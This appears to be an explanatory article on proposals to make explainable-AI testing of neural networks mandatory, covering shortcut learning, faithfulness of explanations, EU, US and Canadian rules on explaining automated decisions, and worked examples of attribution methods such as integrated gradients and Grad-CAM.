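# Mandatory Testing of Neural Networks with Explainable-AI Methods

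## What would the requirement be?

Under this AI governance proposal, a law or a supervisory authority would require anyone who builds or deploys a neural network to test it with explainable-AI methods. These methods produce an account of why a trained model gave an output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), published in *Information Fusion* in 2020, is a common point of reference, but it does not propose such a rule. The phrase "mandatory explainability" can mean at least three different obligations.

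### Test scores and shortcuts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Its input also consists of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray, which pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w, adds up the results and another learned constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is h = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The last layer gives the answer, such as the probability of pneumonia. The weights are set by a training procedure, not by a programmer. The procedure runs the network on many examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An engineer can print out every weight afterwards, but a doctor cannot learn from the printout why one patient's scan came back positive.

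Developers therefore usually judge a network by its results. They hold out a random part of their data as a test set, train the network on the rest, and report accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. This can reveal that a network has merely memorised its examples, but not that it gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy example, in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but when the stars and moons moved to other positions, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels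 would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller, so a test on pictures from the same source cannot show whether a network uses shape, location or pixel count.

Location here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but is irrelevant to the real task. Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical example, a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that staff placed on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital was enough for a fairly good guess. Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this problem, because large datasets usually contain many such cues.

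Much larger models have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Readiness*, by Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025), tested six models on medical questions with and without the accompanying images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, removing the images lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 only from 80.9% to 67.6%. Some of those questions may have been answerable from the text, so the team picked out 175 that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, where chance would give 20%. It was relying partly on cues in the wrong answers. When the researchers replaced all four wrong answers with irrelevant options, its score without images dropped to 20%. Irrelevant options should make the questions easier for anyone who knows the medicine, and with images GPT-5's score did rise, from 66.3% to 90.9%. The older GPT-4o had the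 lowest score on the 175 questions without images, 3.4%, mostly because it declined to answer, which was arguably the best behaviour in the group.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark for chest X-rays, with every image removed. On the held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions and had the same verbal patterns, so the model could use those patterns to score well without seeing an X-ray.

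Both teams found the fault without an explanation method, by removing the image and checking the score. Such a test is easy to run and its result is hard to dispute, but somebody must first suspect which part of the input the model is failing to use. The hope is that an explanation method could point to the metal token before anyone had thought of it.

### What the survey proposed

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 works on explainable AI, sorted them into two classification schemes and proposed a definition. They define an AI system as explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy for that audience to understand. The audience might be a developer, a manager, a doctor, a regulator or someone the decision affects, and an explanation that serves one may be useless to another.

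The definition requires an explanation to be clear but not to be true. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to turn it into a legal test, since a clear but wrong account would pass. The authors' glossary describes an explanation as both an accurate and a comprehensible stand-in for the decision-maker, and they warn against explanations that oversimplify the model. But the formal definition neither requires accuracy nor rules out oversimplification.

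The survey's main division is between models that people can understand directly and models that need a separate explanation. It calls the first kind transparent, though the more common term is interpretable. A short decision tree is an example, because a person can follow it from the first question to the answer without special tools. Interpretability in this sense depends on size, since a reader can inspect the parts of a tree with hundreds of branches but cannot hold the whole in mind. All the types of neural network in the survey require post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training for a model that people cannot read directly.

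Barredo Arrieta and colleagues claim that building models with interpretability in mind has three benefits: it helps developers detect and correct bias in the training data, it makes models more robust by exposing small input changes that could flip the prediction, and it can provide assurance that only meaningful variables drive the output. A mandatory test would mostly rely on the third benefit, since it means catching shortcuts. The survey presents all three as reasons to care about the field, before it reviews the literature, and runs no experiment to measure them.

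The authors also wrote that the field still needed general, quantifiable measures of how good an explanation is, and that without them any claim to explainability has no solid basis. They chose not to design such measures because they thought the research community should first agree on what explainability means. They also held that explainable AI "does not suffice on its own" for the responsible use of AI, which requires attention to fairness, privacy and accountability as well.

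The survey does not propose mandatory testing. The nearest passage reports European Commission guidelines under which an outside party should always audit an AI system that affects fundamental rights. Those guidelines concern audits in general, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add only that explanation methods can contribute to an audit, by helping to explain the system to regulators and others. On how a company should put its AI principles into practice, they lean away from compulsory review, preferring to rely on the awareness and responsibility of employees and to keep approval committees for specific, important issues. The proposal for mandatory testing thus adds a legal obligation, a defined test with consequences for failing it, and by implication the measures of quality that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues left for others to invent.

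Del Ser and Francisco Herrera, who both worked on the survey, have since moved closer to a requirement. Their later paper with colleagues, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser et al., 2025), argues that high-risk systems should be auditable before deployment. It also calls for a list of explainability assessments for each high-risk use, such as credit scoring or sorting job applications. It does not supply the lists, and it describes designing suitable audit measures as an open challenge.

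### Three duties under one name

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. A legislator who wants to require explainability could impose any of three duties on the bank.

One possible requirement is a duty to explain. When a bank's neural network turns down a loan applicant, the bank must tell that person why, for example that their income was too low for the sum requested. Credit and data-protection laws already contain versions of this duty. The explanation is for the applicant, who may want to contest the decision or do better next time, so it should be short and free of jargon.

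Another possible requirement is a duty to test the model. Before launch, an examiner runs an explanation method over thousands of past applications to see which inputs most affect the results. If postcode ranks near the top, the bank may have a problem, because postcode can stand in for race. Applicants need not see the findings, which concern the network as a whole. The letters that satisfy the duty to explain would be a poor substitute for this test, because each covers a single case and can't show a pattern across many applications.

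The third duty is to test the method. The examiner's ranking of inputs comes from software that can itself be wrong. Somebody therefore has to show that the network depends on postcode when the software ranks it near the top, and ignores postcode when the software leaves it off the list. Wrongly omitting an input is the more dangerous error for a regulator, who could then certify a biased network.

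In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish supplying an explanation, making it understandable to its audience, and making it a correct account of how the system reached its output. (The fourth principle is that a system should operate only within the limits of its design.) They point out that a system can meet the first two conditions with a false explanation. They also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. An examiner looking for faults would much rather have a correct account of how a network reached a wrong diagnosis than a wrong account of how it reached a right one.

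Existing debate often fails to distinguish these duties from one another or from auditing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats auditability, transparency and explainability as distinct, and argues that audits make oversight possible even where explanations are lacking. An auditor can go through logs, documentation and training data, or remove the images as Gu and colleagues did, without computing a post-hoc explanation. A law that requires audits therefore does not by itself require testing with explanation methods.

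The duty to test the method is the easiest of the three to forget, but the other two depend on it. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) warns that American and European policy makes explainability central to compliance, although even the best methods often give erroneous or misleading results. The paper argues that AI governance risks becoming a box-ticking exercise unless governments deal with this problem openly. The warning applies most to the applicant's letter and the examiner's ranking, because the people who receive them usually cannot check them.

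### Faithfulness and plausibility

Such a check looks for what researchers call faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does to reach its output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people, so an explanation can have either without the other.

The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained is a clear example. Along with its answers, it produced explanations that referred to the X-ray, some of them indistinguishable from those that human experts had written. If such an explanation attributed a diagnosis of pneumonia to a cloudy patch in the right lung, a radiologist might accept it, and the patient might even have such a patch. But the patch could not be the reason for the model's answer, because the model had no image to work from.

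Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an obviously absurd one would at least put the judge on guard.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, which directly affects how a regulator could run a test. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A panel of doctors who approve a set of explanations has measured only their plausibility. Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon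 learn to trust the highlighted words and would perform better, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model decides.

Interpretable models would not be exempt either. Rudin and others have argued that regulators should prefer them for high-stakes decisions, since the model is its own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other. Their example is attention, the component of a language model that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Many researchers read those weights as an explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

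Researchers cannot directly observe a model's reasoning in a form they could compare with an explanation, so they test faithfulness with indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the verdicts can vary with the task and the model, and describes validation as an open problem. Perfect faithfulness is also unrealistic, because an explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the network computes and so will not match the network's behavior on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or range of inputs. Taken literally, a law that demanded faithful explanations would disqualify every post-hoc method. To be workable, the law would have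 to specify how much unfaithfulness is acceptable, and for which uses.

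## What do current rules demand?

Several laws already require companies to explain decisions in which AI played a part. Two of them, US credit law and the EU's data-protection regulation as the Court of Justice reads it, also require the explanation to match how the company actually reached the decision. None of the main rules in the EU, the US or Canada prescribes a test for whether it does. Current law therefore consists mostly of duties to explain, with some requirements to test the model and almost none to test the explanation method.

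### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the broadest of these laws. One reason for it, according to the European Commission's overview page *AI Act*, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether a hiring or benefits decision put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

The Act's heaviest obligations apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit. Other high-risk systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. If a software firm sells a credit model to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

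Article 13 requires the firm to design the model so that the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply complete, correct and clear instructions. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the model's technical capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" allow for a model that has no such capacity. The Act does not name any explanation method. Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest, briefly mentioning the interpretation tools available to the person in charge.

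Article 11 also requires providers to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates to the authorities that a high-risk system complies, before they sell it. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's general logic, what it optimises for, the relevance of its parameters, and an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret its output. The provider must also document its test procedures, with signed reports and the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

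That last item could matter a good deal because Article 13 is one of those other requirements, so a strict authority could read Annex IV as obliging the provider to show how it measured the quality of its explanations. But the provider chooses the metric, and there is no pass mark. A survey in which bank staff call the explanations clear would count, although it measures only plausibility. Article 15 requires accuracy of the system's output, not of its explanations. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

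The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which postponed them. The date for the stand-alone uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for systems in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the Annex III delay mainly to missing harmonised standards, the technical documents that spell out how to comply. The Act presumes that a company following such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. If the EU ever adopts a threshold for faithfulness, it would naturally belong in one of these standards.

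The new rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Cooley adds that a provider may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations. A credit network that a bank bought in 2026 could therefore run for years without Article 13 applying to it.

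The 2026 amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor. Its remit includes systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can order such a company to provide access to the system and explanations relating to it, and can fine companies that answer its requests with incorrect or misleading information. A false explanation could therefore lead to a fine even without an official measure of faithfulness, but the AI Office would need its own method to prove that the explanation was false.

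### Medical devices and aircraft

The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by their metal tokens shows how the Act treats hospitals and patients differently. As a regulated medical device, it would usually count as high-risk, so from August 2028 the hospital would be entitled to the information listed in Article 13. The Commission can narrow that entitlement where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. The patient would have no right to an explanation under the Act, because Article 86 grants that right only for the uses listed in Annex III.

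Medical device regulators in the US, Canada and the UK published joint, non-binding guiding principles on transparency in 2024. Under these principles, the information given to users should include the device's logic, when available. The principles define explainability by whether a person can understand the account of that logic, which leaves the same gap as the definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

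The AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. When the Commission writes technical rules for AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, but it decides how much of Article 13 to include. The EU's aviation safety agency set out objectives for explainability in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, but only as guidance. The arrangement for machinery is similar. Since the amendment, most of the Act no longer applies to machinery directly, and the Commission must write equivalent health and safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

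### The person affected by a decision

The EU's oldest right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation responsible for processing their data. Lawyers long disagreed about whether these words give a right to have an individual decision explained. Before the AI Act's adoption, a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc reported that an Advocate General, an adviser to the Court of Justice, had interpreted them as giving this right. Under this interpretation, the controller must explain both its method of calculation and its reasons for a particular result.

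The Court itself ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her too great a risk. The Court held that she could require the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

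The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output. It helps with enforcement because anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by entering the changed data. But the company chooses which change to mention. If a higher income and a different postcode would each have reversed the decision, a letter that mentions only income is true but omits the important fact that the postcode also affected the result.

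The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, because a description of some other procedure would not satisfy them. The Vienna court that referred the case also asked whether the information must let the customer check that the decision really rested on it. The judgment sets out no procedure for such a check. It does require a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to submit it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The model's details may therefore reach someone who could verify the explanation, although they are submitted for a different purpose.

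Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, covers more loans than the GDPR right, which depends on a fully automated decision. It applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. The consumer can ask for human intervention, give the lender their own view and request a review. They can also obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. A court might well decide that the explanation must also be true, but Article 18(8) does not require the lender to show that it is.

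The AI Act adds its own right to an explanation, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* contains the consolidated text. The right applies when a deployer relies on the output of an Annex III system for a decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. AI in critical infrastructure, such as the control of a power grid, is exempt. The right also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it, so the GDPR and the credit directive will often displace it in consumer lending. It will probably be used mainly in other areas, such as hiring and education.

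Both parts of the right require little. A company could describe the system's role by stating that the software ranked the applications and a manager chose from the top ten. It might describe the main elements of the decision without explaining how the network computed the ranking. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must equip consumers to challenge the decision effectively. An applicant who wants to show discrimination would need to know what the ranking depended on, not just that software produced it.

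It is also unclear when the right begins. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading people have been able to use the right since 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the Annex III uses high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and courts will have to settle the question.

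The duty under Article 86 falls on the deployer, who may know little about the model. A school that buys exam-scoring software can pass on only what the provider has told it or what the provider's explanation tool displays. If that tool misrepresents how the model scored an exam, the school will give students a false explanation in good faith, and neither the school nor the students can easily notice.

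### American credit notices

The US has required lenders to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The same applies to certain unfavourable changes to existing credit. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

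Regulation B comes closer than any other rule on explanations to requiring faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine its official interpretation, under which the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". If the lender uses a credit-scoring system, the notice may mention only factors that the system scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason.

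Shanklin and colleagues also base this reading on the law's purpose. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons. That can work only if lenders give their real reasons. Otherwise, a lender could refuse someone because of race and cite their income. The notices are also meant to educate applicants, so that they can correct errors or improve their chances next time.

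Lenders nevertheless have to disclose little. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough. Lenders may also choose how to select the reasons. The official interpretation gives two acceptable methods as examples. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. In both, the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons.

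The two methods can give different main reasons for the same score. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 10 points for income and 5 for credit history. Applicants near the pass mark average 20 and 18 points on these factors, while all applicants average 35 and 20. The applicant is 10 points below the near-pass average on income and 13 below it on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 25 and 15, so income is the main reason. Both notices would be accurate in the regulator's sense, because each explains the score relative to a different group.

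A scorecard shows the points for each factor. A neural network combines factors such as income and credit history in ways that depend on the rest of the application, so the lender needs an explanation method to divide the score among them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that does this to choose the reasons in a notice. Regulation B holds the lender responsible for the accuracy of the resulting reasons, but does not require the lender to validate the method beforehand or file evidence that it works.

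In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. The bureau added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders relying on them must still be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. None of these authorities came closer to requiring tests of the explanation method. In 2025 the bureau withdrew the circular, along with much other guidance. This removed its explicit statement that lenders must be able to check their reasons, but as Shanklin and colleagues note, the statute and the official interpretation did not change, so lenders must still give accurate ones.

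In 2026 the bureau also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which could make a lending practice unlawful for disadvantaging a protected group, whatever the lender intended. The regulation still bans treating applicants differently because of race or another protected characteristic. If an explanation shows an examiner that a network relies heavily on postcode, that finding now matters less under Regulation B, unless the lender deliberately used postcode as a stand-in for race.

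### Guidance for banks

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands its own models well enough to rely on them, so the explanation is for the bank's managers and reviewers. This is closer to a duty to test the model than anything in the consumer laws, but the supervisors' instruments are less binding.

The main US text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter known as SR 26-2. On 17 April 2026, it replaced SR 11-7, which had guided American banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other banking agencies. The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends that banks validate a model before its first use and have independent experts analyze it critically. Validation includes assessing whether the model's design is sound. For some models, evaluating the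 theory behind the design may be important, while for others "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. The phrase "interpretability measures" is the guidance's only mention of explanation methods, which it presents as one option among several.

The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that drafts the refusal letters.

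*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew several older documents. One was a handbook for examiners that had treated explainability as a key consideration for complex models. The bulletin also announced that the agencies would soon request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

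Canada has chosen a broader scope. Its banking and insurance supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers models that use AI and machine learning, with no exemption for generative AI. Institutions are to consider explainability in proportion to a model's risk, alongside matters such as data quality and the model's degree of autonomy. The guideline has more force than SR 26-2 because it states what supervisors expect, but each institution chooses its own method and standard of proof.

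The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, covers explanation methods in the most detail, but the Board cannot make binding rules. The paper describes good practice for financial institutions worldwide. It treats explainability as a matter of degree and allows institutions to trade it against performance. For example, some opacity may be justified in a fraud detector that catches more fraud, while credit and insurance decisions may call for a more understandable model.

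Unlike most of the laws, the paper openly describes the weaknesses of post-hoc methods. These methods can add uncertainty, their results can depend on assumptions and on correlations between input features, and some rely on a further model. The Financial Stability Board therefore advises institutions not to depend on a single method and, where appropriate, to combine two or more. This is sensible, but it does not test whether the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods that share an assumption, for instance that income and employment vary independently, can agree and both be wrong.

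Where explanations remain poor, the paper recommends compensating controls such as tighter limits on the model's use, stress tests, comparison with a rival model and closer human oversight. If these do not reduce the risk enough, the institution should consider a more explainable model, or one without AI, even if it performs worse. For multi-step AI agents, the paper suggests logging the intermediate decisions. It also mentions Project Noor, a supervisors' prototype for examining banks' models. The Financial Stability Institute, another international body, has proposed how supervisors' rules might deal with the same limits of explainability.

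The final version appeared on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it kept all 12 practices voluntary and added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. Institutions should still understand how their systems produce results, prefer explainable models where appropriate and add controls where they cannot see how a system works.

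### Is there a test for faithfulness?

The table shows who must give an explanation under each rule, any requirements for the explanation's truth or quality, and whether it must pass a test of faithfulness.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What the rule requires of the explanation | Test or threshold for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 11 and 13, Annex IV (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider to deployers and authorities | Correct instructions; documented metrics of the provider's choice | None |
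| AI Act, Article 86 (start date open to dispute) | Deployer to the person affected | Clear and meaningful | None |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), after C-203/22 | Controller to the person affected | Must describe the procedure actually applied | None |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer | Clear and comprehensible | None |
| Regulation B (US) | Lender to applicant | Must accurately describe the factors actually scored and omit no principal reason | None; the bureau withdrew its guidance on validation in 2025 |
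| SR 26-2 (US, not enforceable) | Model developers to the bank's own reviewers | Interpretability measures are optional | None |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) | Institution to its own reviewers and its supervisor | In proportion to the model's risk | None |
| Financial Stability Board practices (voluntary) | Institution to managers, customers and authorities | Suited to the audience; combine methods where appropriate | None |

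## How do explanation methods work?

Most of the explanation methods an auditor would encounter produce a feature attribution, a list of scores showing how much each input feature contributed to one output. The lists look alike, but the methods differ in what they measure, what access to the model they need and which settings the user must choose. A credit model small enough to work out by hand shows these differences.

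### A credit model with three inputs

Suppose a lender scores an applicant's risk as s = 2ab + c, where a measures debt, b measures how unstable their income is, and c measures late payments. The lender denies credit when s is above 1.8. Debt and unstable income affect the score only in combination, because if either is zero, the product ab is zero. One applicant has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1.5, so s = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The lender denies them credit and now has to state the main reason.

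A neural network with the same behaviour would spread this formula over many weights. Here anyone can read the formula and see exactly what each method captures and omits.

Most attribution methods compare the applicant with a reference input, also called a baseline. The model cannot run without a value for debt, so a method that "removes" the debt replaces it with the reference input's value. The reference applicant here has no debt, a steady income and no late payments. All three inputs are zero, so s = 0 and the lender approves.

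### Gradients

A model's gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to explain image classifiers. Near a given image, they approximated the score for a class by a linear formula, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where I is the list of pixel values and w is the gradient at that image. Pixels with large entries in w, positive or negative, appear bright on a "saliency map". The map shows only which pixels would affect the score most if changed slightly.

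For the credit applicant, the slopes are 2b = 2 for debt, 2a = 2 for unstable income and 1 for late payments. Gradient saliency therefore ranks debt and unstable income equally, above late payments.

This method needs no explicit reference input and only one backward pass through the network. The auditor needs the model itself or an interface that returns gradients. Someone who can only submit inputs can estimate the slopes by changing one feature at a time, which takes three extra runs for the credit model but about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The user also has to choose which output to explain, such as a class's raw score or its probability. The two can have quite different gradients, since a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

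The slope at an input shows only how the output responds to small changes, so it can miss an important feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a slope-based explanation assigns x no importance, even though x caused the whole rise. If a lender's risk score levelled off at high debt, such explanations would omit debt for the most indebted applicants.

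A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. It gives the applicant scores of 2, 2 and 1.5, which add up to 5.5, although s is only 3.5. The method counts the interaction twice, because debt and unstable income each get credit for the whole of 2ab.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids both problems. It uses the slopes along a straight line from the reference r to the input x:

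IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. The method averages the slope for feature i over all points on the line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved. The slope for debt is 2b, which rises evenly from 0 to 2 along the line and so averages 1. Debt moves a distance of 1, so its score is 1. Unstable income gets the same score. The slope for late payments is always 1 and the distance is 1.5, so their score is 1.5.

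The three scores add up to 3.5, the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It holds for any smooth path, because adding up all the small changes along the way gives the total change. Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic, since a computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. The team found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. With 20 steps, their formula gives debt and unstable income 1.05 each, and the three scores add up to 3.6. With one step, it gives the same result as gradient times input.

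### Choosing the reference

Integrated gradients divides the difference in output between the input and the reference among the features, so the scores depend on the reference. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has the same debt, a = 1, but a steady income and no late payments. This person also has s = 0. Debt is now the same for both people, so it gets a score of 0. Unstable income now gets 2 and late payments still get 1.5. The main reason therefore changes from late payments to unstable income, although the model, the applicant and the total of 3.5 are unchanged.

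*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the same kind of example with the product of two inputs and describes both answers as valid relative to their references. Not every reference is sensible, though, and zero often only reflects how someone coded the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the output of a simple model for a man, with sex as one of the inputs and zeros as the reference. His sex gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. An examiner looking for sex discrimination would therefore find it only in the second version.

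For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and for which the model's score is close to zero, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − rᵢ, so with a black reference, a black pixel gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. This matters in radiology, where a collapsed lung appears as an unusually dark area. Averaging over many references avoids dependence on one colour, but the user then has to decide which images to include.

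### Heat maps from inside an image network

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the maps from the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex but still have a location. They first compute a weight for each map Aₖ by averaging the gradient of the class score y over all Z positions in the grid:

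αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

They then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The credit model doesn't use images, so this example uses the pneumonia classifier that relied on metal tokens. Suppose that one detector responds to metal and has a weight of 0.5 for pneumonia, and a second responds to cloudy tissue and has a weight of 0.2. In the corner with the token, the first detector outputs 4 and the second outputs 0, so the heat map shows 0.5 × 4 = 2. Over the lung, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 3, so the map shows 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the brightest area would be at the token.

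Grad-CAM maps the image regions containing patterns that raise the score for a chosen class. It sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the class. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, so it could not separate a small token from the tissue next to it. To add detail, they multiply the map by the output of guided backpropagation, a gradient method that drops negative signals on the way back through the network. The auditor needs access to the activations and gradients of an internal layer, and must choose the class and the layer but not a reference input. Maps from earlier layers distinguish less well between classes.

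Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the quantity being passed back relevance, and require each layer to hold the same total. Their basic rule divides the relevance Rₖ of a neuron k among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

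R(i←k) = Rₖ × zᵢₖ / Σₕ zₕₖ

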